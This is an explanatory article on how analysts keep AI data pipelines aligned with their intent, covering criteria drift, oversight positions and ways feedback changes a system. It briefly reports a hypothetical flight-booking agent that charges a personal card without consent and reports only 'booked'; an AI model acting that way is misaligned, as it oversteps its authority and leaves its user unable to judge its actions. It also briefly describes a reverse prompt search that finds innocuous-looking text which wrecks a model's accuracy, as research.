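# Human feedback from analysts in AI pipelines

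## What does it mean for an analyst to keep an AI pipeline aligned with intent?

An AI pipeline is a series of steps, at least one of them done by an AI model, that turns inputs into outputs someone relies on. For example, a pipeline might turn court judgments into a searchable table, or sort a company's incoming email and draft the replies. The analyst is the person who knows what the output is for and judges or corrects it. Her intent is what she wants from the pipeline, including requirements she has not yet put into words. Keeping the pipeline aligned with intent means noticing where its outputs depart from what she wants and changing the pipeline so that later outputs come closer.

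Feedback is any human judgement or action that someone uses to change what the system does next. An analyst's complaint counts as feedback if she types it into the model's instructions, but not if she only mentions it to a colleague. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) splits the exchange between a person and an AI into a forward path, which brings the AI's outputs to the person through an interface, and a feedback path, which gives the person control over the system. An analyst can correct only what she sees through the forward path.

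Much of the feedback used to train today's AI models comes from hired raters rather than analysts. These raters compare or score outputs for a developer and have no stake in the result. In *SPEAR*, Long and Chilton (2026) write that the developer usually collects human feedback, trains the model on it, and releases the model as aligned. They object that people's intentions are rarely complete or stable so early in the process. Many people learn what they want only by seeing what the system produces, and their criteria for a good output can change as they grade more outputs (criteria drift).

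End users, by contrast, rely on the finished output and may never see how the pipeline produced it. One person can hold both roles, though. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI agents, systems that carry out many steps with little human direction, stop to request the user's approval, which makes the user an overseer as well.

The whole pipeline, not just the model, has to match the intent. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) offers a thought experiment about two clinical tools built on the same model. One tool passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first answer. The other makes the model collect the patient's history, current medications and allergies before it recommends anything. The tools behave differently,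 but no test of the model alone could tell them apart. Vishwarupe and colleagues also ran an experiment with 180 transcripts from three leading models, in which the same prompt, written to make answers easier to check, raised one model to the top of their checkability scale and left another where it was. An analyst who swaps in a new model therefore has to check the outputs again, even if she has changed nothing else.

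### A hypothetical complaints pipeline

A hypothetical analyst at a health regulator runs a pipeline that extracts suspected side effects from 10,000 patient complaints. Ordinary software first removes duplicates. A language model then reads each complaint and fills in a row with the medicine and the side effect. A last step merges rows that describe the same effect, counts them, and produces a ranked table for the end user, the regulator's safety committee. The analyst's written instruction to the model is "For each complaint, list the medicine and every side effect the patient says it caused."

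One patient writes: "The new blood pressure tablets give me a dry mouth, which I can live with. What I can't accept is forty minutes on hold to the pharmacy. I fell twice in the kitchen last month and I can't stand by the phone that long." The pipeline returns this row:

| Medicine | Side effect |
|---|---|
| Blood pressure tablets | Dry mouth |

The row follows the instruction, because the patient blames the tablets only for a dry mouth. But a drug safety analyst would want to see this complaint because of the falls, since a blood pressure medicine can lower blood pressure enough to make a person faint. She wanted every event that might be a side effect, whether or not the patient had made the connection, but she asked only for effects the patient blamed on the drug. She can't see the omission from the table, because the row looks complete. If sixty other patients mention a fall in passing,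 the committee will see many reports of dry mouth and none of falls.

### Three places where intent can be lost

*Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) starts from a change in how people use computers. In a spreadsheet, a person picks each operation, such as searching a column or deleting a row. With a generative model, the person describes an outcome and leaves the operations, and the many small decisions they involve, to the software. The paper divides the resulting problem into agreeing on what the AI should do (specification alignment), agreeing on how it should do it (process alignment), and checking what it did (evaluation alignment).

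In specification alignment, the user states the outcome she wants, checks whether the system has interpreted it as she meant, and refines the interpretation until it is close enough. The running example is the request "Write a TODO app", which leaves out the programming language, the platform and the features. A coding assistant can reply with its interpretation, such as an app in JavaScript and HTML where users add and delete items, and the user can correct that before reading any code. The complaints pipeline missed the falls because it misinterpreted the request at this stage. If it had first restated the request as, for example, "events the patient blames on the medicine, leaving out other health events", the analyst would have had a fair chance of catching the mistake.

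Such a restatement can also come during the work or after it. Terry and colleagues accept this when correcting a result takes no more effort than correcting the request, but want confirmation beforehand when actions are expensive, dangerous or hard to undo. A trial run on fifty complaints is easy to discard, but a table is hard to retract once the committee has issued a warning based on it.

Even with a perfect instruction, the pipeline would still have missed falls if the model had read only the first page of each complaint to cut costs, or if the merging step had filed "fell in the kitchen" under household accidents. These are faults in process alignment. Long and Chilton give a starker example, in which a traveller tells an agent to book a flight to a conference. The agent finds that the company's payment account has expired, books the flight on the traveller's personal card without their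 agreement, and reports that it is booked.

People need some view of a process to control it, but an AI's actual process may be too strange or too long to follow. For such cases, Terry and colleagues suggest a "surrogate process", a simpler version that the user can read and edit. They cite a spreadsheet tool by Liu and colleagues that generates code, translates it into plain-language steps, and writes new code from the steps after the user edits them. Participants in Liu's user study found the steps useful for understanding and debugging the code.

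Evaluation alignment, the remaining kind, covers the help a person gets in verifying that an output meets her goals and, more demandingly, in understanding it. The complaints table gives the analyst almost no such help, because she would have to reopen the original text to find the falls. An extra column for health events that the model detected but left out would make the gap easy to see. Long and Chilton's flight agent shows the same contrast. A message giving the $350 fare and an arrival half an hour past the deadline lets the traveller judge whether the task went well, while "Your flight is confirmed" shows only that it is over.

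Published test scores are little help in predicting how well an AI model will let an analyst check its answers or control the process. Vishwarupe and colleagues had two trained coders review eleven well-known benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. None scored whether an answer helps the user check it, and only one partly measured the user's control over the process. Five more benchmarks didn't score checking either. The audit covered only what the tests measure, so it doesn't show how checkable the models' answers are.

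Terry and colleagues support their scheme with case studies of existing products, and it is better read as a way to sort faults than as a finding. Its three categories overlap. The plain-language steps in the spreadsheet tool serve all three, and the missing falls began as a specification fault and persisted because the table was hard to check. Sorting faults is still useful because different kinds need different repairs. For example, rewording the model's instruction won't fix a merging step that treats falls as household accidents.

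The scheme also describes a single round of request and result, whereas an analyst may run the same pipeline every week. Long and Chilton therefore add two concerns that build up over time. The first is that the system adapts to the person. If a traveller once accepts a more distant airport to save $100, the system may make that the default for every later trip. The second is that the person adapts to the system, and after several good bookings may read only the summary. The regulator's analyst runs both risks, since the pipeline may turn a correction meant for one odd batch into a rule, and after a month of good tables she may stop opening the complaints.

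### Where "human in the loop" comes from

People commonly call arrangements like hers "human in the loop". Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, and argue that one person now combines the roles from all three, having to prevent harm, authorise actions and supply training material.

In machine control, the loop was physical, with signals travelling from the sensors to the operator and instructions travelling back to the motors. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how operators remotely control undersea vehicles that can do part of the job themselves. Sheridan called this supervisory control. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) quotes a definition of it in which a computer runs its own control loop while human operators program it from time to time and continually receive information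 from it.

In the debate on weapons, "human in the loop" is about permission. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorts robotic weapons into those that attack only on a human command (in the loop), those that attack under the supervision of an operator who can override them (on the loop), and those that attack without any human input (out of the loop). It counts a weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the operator is effectively out of the loop. American policy focuses on the quality of the judgement. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In June 2026 a Senate committee endorsed similar wording in its draft of the annual defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel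 Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

Machine learning researchers mean something different. In interactive machine learning, people label examples or correct results, and the model uses their input to improve. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) shows that the usage has stretched to cover both an annotator who labels whichever examples a model is least sure about and a manager who could, in theory, overrule a hiring algorithm.

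Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would apply the phrase much more narrowly. They argue that in most deployed decision systems nothing returns to where it started, so there is no loop, and the phrase only makes the product seem safe. They accept that interactive machine learning has a real loop, but add that its designers did not build it to provide oversight. The distinction matters to the regulator's analyst because she may need one correction both to teach the pipeline and to provide oversight. If she marks the dry-mouth row as incomplete and the pipeline learns from the mark, next week's table may include falls, but today's table will still go to the committee without them unless she can also hold it back.

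### "The human is the loop"

Researchers in visual analytics, the field that combines interactive displays with data analysis, had a different complaint. *The human is the loop* (Endert, Hossain and colleagues, 2014) takes "human in the loop" to mean that an algorithm does the work and occasionally consults an expert for corrections. It argues that this approach is bound to produce tools that are hard to use. Analysts get results out of context and controls that make sense only to someone who knows the algorithm, so they are overwhelmed by settings instead of data.

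Their alternative starts from what analysts already do, using Pirolli and Card's model, in which analysts alternate between foraging for relevant material and building hypotheses from it. The software should learn from the actions that make up this work and show its results where the analyst is working. One of their prototypes, Analyst's Workspace, lets people spread documents across a large screen. They designed it for collections like a test set of 4,474 mostly invented news stories, about thirteen of which relate to a hidden threat. An analyst can pick two documents and request a chain of others that connects them. In their example, she finds the chain weak, looks through the neighbours of one of its documents, and adds two better links by hand, all within her own layout.

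Endert and colleagues call this a hypothesis and illustrate it with four of their own projects. In one, they compare their method with a conventional clustering algorithm on 1,000 artificial points arranged as a flower. The conventional algorithm mixed the stalk with the petals, while theirs separated them once a user had indicated which groups to split and recombine. This shows that a little guidance can improve an algorithm's output, but not whether it helps analysts reach better findings. The algorithms also predate today's language models, which accept instructions in plain words and so remove some of the obscure settings, but the point about context still holds. If the regulator's analyst already sorts complaints into folders by medicine and underlines the worrying passages, a tool that learns from the folders and underlining adds little work. A separate screen that requires a score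 from one to five for every row adds more, and the score doesn't record which sentence worried her.

### In the loop, on the loop, after the fact

Baum and Laux distinguish the positions by what happens if the person does nothing. When she is in the loop, the process cannot produce effective output without her. When she is on the loop, the process runs by default, and she watches and can stop or change it. In after-the-fact review, she inspects outputs that have already taken effect, so her corrections can only shape later ones.

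| Position | In the complaints pipeline | If the analyst does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | She must sign off the table before the committee gets it | The committee gets no table |
| On the loop | Rows appear on the committee's screen after an hour, and she can hold any of them back | The rows appear |
| After-the-fact review | Each month she reads a sample of the complaints behind past tables and changes the instruction | The pipeline carries on as before |

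A gate and a switch can look similar on screen, since the gate may be a button marked "approve" and the switch a countdown with a button marked "stop". A delayed review can still come before an error takes effect. If the analyst reads a whole week's rows on Friday and the committee sees nothing until she has finished, she can still prevent the error.

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) recommends advance approval for separate decisions with plenty of time between them, such as planning a trajectory. It recommends on-the-loop supervision when a person may be too slow to decide or doesn't need to approve everything. By that reasoning, an analyst could approve one table a week, but could hardly approve 10,000 rows one at a time.

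These definitions describe an analyst's position, not how well she fills it. An analyst who signs every table unread is still in the loop by Baum and Laux's test, since the committee would get nothing without her signature. Baum and Laux treat effective oversight as a further requirement, for which she must also have the information, ability and authority to step in. How often people manage this is an empirical question. An analyst may also hold several positions at once, such as signing off the weekly table while auditing last month's. When she rewrites the instruction to cover falls, she takes up another position, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory, because she is setting the limits within which the pipeline will run when she is not watching.

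## Can analysts say what they want before they see the outputs?

The regulator's analyst asked for the table to include falls only after reading a complaint that mentioned one. She might or might not have thought of falls if asked on the first day to list everything the table should contain. Many methods for checking a pipeline start from a list of criteria, which are stated tests that an output passes or fails, and assume that somebody can write the list at the outset.

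*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of EvalGen, a tool that turns a person's grades into automatic tests. After watching nine people try to write grading criteria, the researchers came to doubt that people can do this before they see outputs. They named the problem "criteria drift" and described it as circular, because people need criteria to grade outputs but also work out their criteria by grading.

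### How EvalGen works

EvalGen suits a user who doesn't want to reread a hundred outputs every time she changes her prompt. GPT-4 reads the prompt and suggests criteria in plain language, such as a word limit or a tone. The user edits them, deletes some and adds her own. She also chooses whether to check each criterion with ordinary code or with an AI judge, a language model that grades the outputs of another model or pipeline. Code can count words reliably, but checking whether a row leaves out a health event requires an AI judge.

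GPT-4 then writes several candidate tests for each criterion, since any one may crash or implement the criterion incorrectly, and EvalGen runs them on all the outputs. While the user waits, she grades outputs one at a time with a thumbs up or thumbs down. EvalGen treats a thumbs up as a pass on every criterion, so a candidate test that fails that output drops in the ranking. A thumbs down is less informative because it doesn't show which criterion the output failed.

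When she clicks "I'm Tired" to stop grading, EvalGen keeps the candidate test for each criterion that best matches her grades. A report card shows how closely each test, and the set as a whole, matches her grades. She can instead grade at least five outputs before she picks any criteria.

### Coverage and false failures

The report card is based on coverage, which is the share of bad outputs that the tests catch, and the false failure rate, which is the share of good outputs that they wrongly fail. A set of tests fails an output if any test in the set fails it, so adding a test can raise either number but never lower it.

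EvalGen combines the two into an alignment score, the harmonic mean of coverage and one minus the false failure rate:

alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − false failure rate) ÷ (coverage + 1 − false failure rate)

The score is the harmonic mean of coverage and one minus the false failure rate. In one published trial, coverage was 0.73 and the false failure rate was 0.39, so the score was 2 × 0.73 × 0.61 ÷ (0.73 + 0.61), or 66.5%. (One passage in the paper describes the score as the harmonic mean of coverage and the false failure rate itself, but all the published scores fit the formula used here.) A harmonic mean is low whenever either input is low, so tests that fail every output score zero even though they catch all the bad ones.

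That trial was part of a comparison with SPADE, an earlier system that writes criteria and picks tests without a human choosing between them. Shankar and colleagues ran both systems on two pipelines. One extracted facts such as symptoms and medications from 84 medical transcripts, leaving out personal details. The other wrote sales descriptions for 100 Amazon products. Two of the researchers graded every output by hand and found 27 bad ones in the medical set and 49 in the product set.

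| | Products, EvalGen | Products, SPADE | Medical, EvalGen | Medical, SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | 4 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Coverage | 73% | 49% | 33% | 33% |
| False failure rate | 39% | 39% | 10% | 10% |
| Alignment | 66.46% | 54.35% | 48.29% | 48.29% |

On product descriptions, EvalGen caught far more of the bad ones than SPADE did, with fewer than half as many tests. One of SPADE's tests searched for phrases like "never order" and "disappointed", while EvalGen used an AI judge to check that the description stayed positive. On the medical transcripts, human input shortened the list of tests but did not improve alignment. SPADE added a test for neutral tone, which the researchers had not chosen as a criterion.

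Neither result is good enough to leave the tests unattended. On the product descriptions, EvalGen's tests missed about 13 of the 49 bad ones and wrongly failed about 20 of the 51 good ones. On the medical transcripts, they let through two thirds of the bad outputs. The comparison also doesn't isolate the value of human criteria, because the two systems select tests differently. SPADE used every grade, while EvalGen had only 16 per pipeline. But EvalGen's criteria came from the researchers, two of whom had graded all the outputs, so the trial is weak evidence about criteria that people write before seeing any outputs.

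### What the nine practitioners did

Nine people who built products with language models took part in the user study and had up to 40 minutes with EvalGen. The sample pipeline took 100 tweets and extracted up to three well-known people or organisations from each. Six participants began with the suggested criteria, one wrote a criterion first, and two graded outputs first. Eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggestions matched what they wanted.

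Five of them changed their minds about the criteria once they started grading. Some wanted to add criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they had not imagined, which EvalGen didn't let them do without starting again. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing how often the model broke this rule, they wanted to require it only of most names. One of them twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed fine, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

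Participants also meant different things by criteria that looked clear. They generally had a criterion against hashtags. One meant that the model should not extract Nike at all from a tweet containing "#Nike". Another wanted the model to extract Nike without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same test, a search for the "#" character, which suited only the second. Grading more outputs could not have helped the first participant, because all the candidate tests for the criterion were based on the same misreading.

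The nine participants rated the tests' alignment with their grades on a scale from 1 to 7, giving scores of 6, 5, 3, 4, 5, 3, 1, 2 and 5. The median was 4, the midpoint of the scale. Shankar and colleagues attribute the low ratings mainly to participants' uncertainty about their own criteria. The hashtag case suggests that problems with the tool also contributed.

### DocWrangler and the unfinished question

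EvalGen's participants mostly judged outputs from a prompt that someone else had written. With DocWrangler, the problem arises earlier, while people are still writing the pipeline. It is a workspace for pipelines that use language models to extract, classify and summarise large collections of documents. Shankar is the corresponding author of its paper, *Steering Semantic Data Processing With DocWrangler* (2025).

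The paper describes three gulfs. The gulf of comprehension lies between the user and the data, because nobody can read all the documents. The gulf of specification lies between the user and the pipeline, because she has to work out what she wants and then put it into instructions. The gulf of generalisation lies between the pipeline and the data, because a clear instruction can still fail on long or unusual documents. The complaints pipeline can have all three at once. Its analyst can't read 10,000 complaints, she didn't think to ask the model to look for falls, and it may overlook a fall on page six even after she has asked.

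DocWrangler has a feature for each gulf. Users can attach notes to documents and outputs as they read. When they ask for a better prompt, a model uses the current prompt, the notes and some sample documents to suggest a rewrite, with the changes marked. After each run, an AI judge checks five outputs and, if it finds errors, proposes splitting the task into smaller steps. In the paper's example, an analyst asks how much discomfort patients show, meaning how ill at ease they seem with the doctor, but the model reports their physical pain. She writes a note pointing this out, and the model suggests a prompt about behaviour instead.

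Ten people tried the system in one-hour sessions. None began by reading the documents. They wrote an instruction, looked at the outputs and used them to work out what to ask. One participant asked whether patients trusted their doctors, got "true" for every transcript, and switched to a five-point scale, which showed some variation. A doctor who had asked only for symptoms noticed that a few outputs also gave the patient's medical history, found this useful, and changed the prompt to ask for it. In cases like this, seeing the outputs changed what the analyst asked for as well as what counted as a good answer. Another participant considered writing a rubric for an AI judge, but realised they would have to review many outputs first, and again after each change to the pipeline.

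The paper separates the difficulty of discovering an intent from the difficulty of expressing it, which its own features had treated as one. A person can have either difficulty without the other. *Interaction-Augmented Instruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone editing a picture who wants to change "the upper-right flower petal". She knows which petal she means, and pointing would identify it, but the model may not find it from the words. Seeing more outputs won't help her much. The regulator's analyst had the opposite problem, because "include any fall" is easy to write once she has thought of it.

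DocWrangler's public version recorded more than 1,500 pipeline runs over two months, and its logs suggest that many users wanted help both working out what they wanted and putting it into words. They used the prompt rewriter 150 times, more than half of them without first writing a note. One user turned "Extract the information from the ledger" into a ten-line specification this way. It is unclear from the logs whether that user already had all ten lines in mind or hadn't thought of some of them before. The users were self-selected, and the ten people in the study came from the online community around the software on which DocWrangler runs.

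A longer, clearer specification may be no closer to what the person wanted. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model clarified grading rubrics without seeing any human grades. The AI judges then agreed more with one another, but no more with people. In *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced annotators chose the better of two answers in 100 cases. They were right 92% of the time with rubrics written by people, but only 61% with rubrics written by a model. Most of EvalGen's users liked the criteria GPT-4 suggested, but that is weak evidence that the criteria were the right ones.

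### Intent shared among several people

So far the intent has belonged to one person. When several analysts and their AI agents work on the same material, each can drift separately, and one may not know about an assumption that another made a month earlier. *IntentLint* (Feng, Zhao and Crisan, 2026) describes a tool built for this situation in computational notebooks, which are documents that mix code, results and comments.

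When an analyst types a request to the AI, IntentLint infers her intent and proposes a rule for the team. Each rule has a name, an author, a description, a condition that triggers it and a severity level, ranging from information to error. If she accepts the rule, everyone on the project shares it. IntentLint also checks each new request against the existing rules before any code exists. For example, if an analyst asks for a "correlation analysis of all the variables", it warns her that the data reference is ambiguous and suggests more specific wording. In the complaints pipeline, a second analyst who asked for "side effects by medicine" could get a warning that her colleague's rule also counts falls as side effects.

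Feng and colleagues had 16 people with data analysis experience work for 20 minutes with IntentLint and 20 with an ordinary coding assistant. Participants edited their requests more often with IntentLint than with the assistant (75 times versus 40) and edited code directly less often (18 times versus 33). Some of the extra request edits may reflect IntentLint's suggestions for rewording. Participants accepted 86 of the 157 rules it proposed. They turned some down because a one-off decision didn't justify a lasting rule, and others because a rule would restrict colleagues while the analysis was still exploratory.

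Drift took a different form here, as people tended to give rules a low severity while the data was unfamiliar and to raise it as they learned more. False alarms were also a problem, because two analysts could set off a conflict warning by using the same variable name in unrelated places.

Feng and colleagues measured how people worked and did not set out to test whether the analyses got better. Each participant worked alone in a notebook filled in beforehand to look like colleagues' work, so nobody had to negotiate a rule with the person who wrote it. The sessions were also too short to show what happens when a rule becomes outdated. If the analyst who wrote the falls rule later narrows her definition to falls that led to an injury, her colleagues will still be corrected under the old rule until someone changes it.

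### Does drift mean that nobody can fix criteria in advance?

Shankar and colleagues draw the strong conclusion from their nine participants that nobody can completely determine the criteria before people have judged outputs. They suspect that criteria may never settle, and they compare evaluation to a court, where new cases keep reshaping the standard.

The word "completely" matters because a claim about all requirements differs from a claim about the important ones. It is easy to believe, and hard to refute, that some requirement will surface late in an open-ended task. But the same paper contains a counterexample to the claim that the important ones can't come first. The ban on personal details in the medical pipeline came from privacy law, so the researchers knew about it without seeing any outputs. The product pipeline's word limit and ban on links were also in the prompt from the start.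 Forty minutes with one small task can show that criteria changed, but not that they would have kept changing.

Later work supports the milder claim. Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, asked 12 practitioners to refine AI-generated scores for material such as résumés and essays, and again people worked out their criteria gradually as they read. This is a partial replication at best, since the two teams overlap and the study was preliminary work for designing a new tool, Attune. Attune compares records with one another and derives scoring criteria from the comparisons. Eight experts who tried it mostly agreed with its criteria quickly and seldom deleted any, though they did add some, such as the patient's age in emergency triage, because blood loss is more dangerous for a child. Drawing criteria from the data may reduce the drift. The quick agreement could also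 reflect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

Criteria can also remain stable. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts helped develop the criteria for a chatbot, and the criteria needed no major structural changes when the experts later used the chatbot themselves. But the experts had already reviewed some of its outputs while the criteria were being developed, so the case is evidence only that criteria can settle after people have seen examples.

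Drift can also be read as ordinary learning under a new name. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) credits Kulesza and colleagues with describing "concept evolution" in 2014, in which people revise their idea of a category as they label examples. The 2023 paper's remedy was a "Not Sure" button that sent hard cases to a folder for later. Shankar and colleagues themselves point to teachers who revise a marking scheme after seeing students' common mistakes. This reading, in which the language model is incidental, fits much of what happened in the EvalGen study.

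The proper nouns example fits less well. Nothing in the study shows that those two participants had wanted "most" all along. They saw what the model could do and adjusted their standard to match. An analyst who learns from the outputs that falls matter has improved her criteria. But if she comes to accept missing half the falls because the pipeline does so in every batch, she has lowered them in a way the safety committee would object to. Both changes would look the same in a log of revised criteria, so she needs to record the reason for each.

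Some apparent drift may be plain inconsistency. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate research ideas in two sessions, typically about three weeks apart, with one idea appearing in both. The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which is within what chance could produce. Individual ratings moved much more, and the reliability was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings. Yet the weight people gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not detectably change, which suggests that people can change a grade without changing their criteria. However, the study could not have detected the kind of drift seen with EvalGen, because the researchers rated every idea on the same eight scales and could not add others.

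Zhang and colleagues also tuned an AI system to the first round of ratings and let it choose ideas for the second. Its new choices scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, but the unchanged idea's score rose by more than that. Since that rise was uncertain, it's safer to say that the tuning brought no demonstrable gain than that drift cancelled out a real one.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found shifts and disagreements over three rounds in which people graded model outputs, even after the task was simplified. The graders merged several criteria into a few overall impressions and relied on surface cues such as length and the number of references. These shifts seem less like learning, which is a second reason not to treat every revision as progress.

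### When the standard has to come first

In some work, the standard should stay the same throughout, whatever the reason for changing it. The first job applicant reviewed should face the same test as the last. One expert who tried Attune for scoring student essays said it is easy to be harsh on the first few, either without a rubric or with one that someone else wrote in advance. Writing the rubric early therefore doesn't guarantee fairness if graders first learn what it means while scoring real candidates.

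Counts over time also need a fixed definition. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) had three models label the same texts under different definitions of a concept. One definition of assassination included failed attempts, while another required the target to die. All three models switched their label for a text when the definition changed. If the regulator's analyst adds falls to her instruction in June, the committee will see reports of falls jump that month, though patients may be falling no more often.

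Even if her criteria drift, an analyst can still fix a standard. She can work out the criteria on a trial batch, changing them as often as she likes, and then freeze them before she grades anything that counts. Legal requirements go in before the trial. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of recommendations for using AI judges, advises writing down the concept to be measured, the criteria that stand for it and where those criteria fall short. It also advises starting from the purpose of the evaluation rather than from whatever the judge can grade.

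If she revises the criteria later, she must also deal with the results she already has. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) proposes finding the records that a new definition could affect, relabelling them automatically where the answer is certain, and having people review the rest. For the falls, she could start by searching the old complaints for words like "fell" and "fall". "I fell twice in the kitchen" is easy to label, but a person needs to review "I fell asleep at the wheel", which may also need a new criterion.

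## How does a judgement change what the system does?

Suppose the regulator's analyst comments on the dry-mouth row: "This patient fell twice. List falls even if the patient doesn't blame the medicine." The comment will change next week's table only if a person or some software puts it where the pipeline will use it. They could add it to the model's instructions, save it in a store of past corrections that the pipeline searches when a similar complaint arrives, use it to change the AI judge that decides which rows pass, or train a model on it. These four routes are listed roughly from easiest to hardest to undo. Feedback that software infers from the analyst's actions on a display can take the same routes.

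*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that improve AI systems with written feedback. It sorts them by when the feedback takes effect rather than by who gave it, because the same words can have different effects at different times. Telling a model that step 3 of its working has an error changes one answer but not the model itself. A judgement that one answer is better than another, once used in training, affects every answer the model gives afterwards.

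### Editing the instruction or splitting a step

The analyst can add a sentence to the instruction: "Also list any fall or faint, whether or not the patient blames the medicine." The prompt for every complaint in the next run then includes that sentence, and if it gives bad results, she deletes it. The workspace in *Steering Semantic Data Processing With DocWrangler* keeps each version of a prompt in a tree, so a user can return to an old version and branch off from it. After an edit, the workspace reruns only the changed step and the steps that follow.

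If a step is too big for the model, better wording won't help, so DocWrangler proposes splitting the step. For long medical transcripts, it suggests cutting each transcript into chunks, running the original instruction on each chunk and combining the answers. The same split would suit a long complaint that mentions a fall on page six.

Sometimes the better fix is to remove the language model from a step. Two participants in the DocWrangler study had a model merge symptoms across patients, and it reduced both knee pain and back pain to "pain". They replaced the model with ordinary code that counted matching phrases. The code kept knee pain and back pain separate, but it also counted "knee pain" and "pain in the knee" as two symptoms.

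Software can also do the rewriting. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a method that needs a starting prompt, a set of example tasks and a way to score the results. It works in rounds:

1. GEPA runs the pipeline on a few examples and collects a score for each, along with any written explanation of what went wrong, such as an error message.
2. A language model reads the current prompt, the record of the run and the explanations, and rewrites the prompt for one step of the pipeline.
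3. If the new prompt scores better on the same few examples, GEPA adds it to a pool and tests it on a separate validation set.
4. GEPA picks a prompt from the pool to rewrite next. It chooses at random among prompts that do best on at least one validation example, favouring those that lead on many.

The last step matters because a search that always rewrites whichever prompt has the best average score tends to get stuck on one that did well early. On four benchmarks, that simpler rule gained 6 points over the starting prompts, while GEPA's rule gained 12.

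Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised the average score of Qwen3 8B, a small open model, from 45.2 to 54.9 by rewriting its prompts. Reinforcement learning, which changed the model's weights, reached 48.9 and used 24,000 trial runs per benchmark, against an average of about 3,900 for GEPA. Reinforcement learning still scored higher on competition mathematics, 38 to 32. The prompts GEPA wrote for Qwen also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points, so a good prompt can help a model it wasn't written for.

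No analyst took part in these tests. The explanations came from the benchmarks' own scoring, and Agrawal and colleagues mention comments from human graders only as another possible input to GEPA. The regulator's analyst has one comment and no scored examples. She could still ask a model to rewrite her instruction, but GEPA couldn't test whether the rewrite was an improvement until she had graded some complaints.

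An instruction applies to every case, so adding a line can affect unrelated cases. Agrawal and colleagues demonstrated this by running GEPA in reverse to search for additions that seem harmless but lower scores. Adding irrelevant facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%, mainly because the model printed the placeholder from the answer template instead of an answer. An analyst is unlikely to write something that damaging by accident, since finding it took a deliberate search, but the result is still a reason to rerun old cases after an edit that seems harmless.

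### Storing the correction for later

After a year of corrections, the instruction may have become a long list of exceptions, most of them irrelevant to any one complaint. Some systems therefore store each correction separately and retrieve it when it seems to apply.

*Agent Learning from Human Feedback (ALHF)*, published in 2025 by the data software company Databricks, gives the example of an assistant that answers questions about databases. The assistant recommends a date function that works in several kinds of database but not in PostgreSQL, the kind its users prefer. An expert comments that answers should be compatible with PostgreSQL. When someone later asks how to find the difference between two dates, the assistant retrieves the comment, adds PostgreSQL to its documentation search, and writes an answer that works in PostgreSQL.

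Databricks describes two problems such a system must solve. One is deciding the comment's scope, which should include later questions about database code but not a question about which charting tool to use. The other is assignment, or working out which parts of the system should change. In the example, both the search and the written answer had to change. In the complaints pipeline, the falls comment applies to the step that reads complaints, and perhaps also to the merging step, if that step files falls under household accidents.

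Databricks tested the assistant on questions about its own documentation. With up to 32 comments, its score for meeting experts' expectations rose from 11.7% to nearly 80% on questions it had not seen, and its score for completeness rose by 12 percentage points. AI judges scored the answers. Databricks wrote the comments from the same list of expectations that it then tested, so the result shows that the assistant can apply what people tell it, but not how well the method works when experts' comments are vague or contradict one another.

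A stored correction has no effect if the software doesn't retrieve it. A search for complaints that resemble "I fell twice in the kitchen" may miss a patient who writes "my legs gave way". The software may also store something the person never said. In one case from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), an assistant suggested audiobooks narrated by their authors, and the user changed the subject to a passport. The memory software recorded that the user preferred author-narrated audiobooks and had chosen one.

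Even an accurate note can be applied where it doesn't fit. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) reports agents that applied one user's preferences to other people, or let an old preference influence an answer after the user had replaced it. *MindMemOS* (2026) tries to prevent one such error by keeping corrections that matter only to the current task out of long-term memory. For the regulator, "Ignore the first page" may be right for a single batch of scanned forms with cover sheets, but as a lasting rule it would discard the start of every complaint.

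### Adjusting the judge

An AI judge can hold back bad rows or choose the best of several drafts. If the analyst teaches it that a row without the falls should fail, the judge can stop the dry-mouth row from reaching the committee. But it can't add the falls to the row, so the pipeline has to try again or a person has to fill them in.

Databricks' *MemAlign* teaches a judge from written comments. When an expert explains a grade, the software extracts a general guideline. If the judge graded the example wrong, the software saves the example too. The judge reads all the guidelines and the most similar saved examples before grading something new. For the falls comment, the guideline might be "Fail a row that omits a fall", and the example would be the complaint about the kitchen. If the analyst changes her mind, she can delete or overwrite the record.

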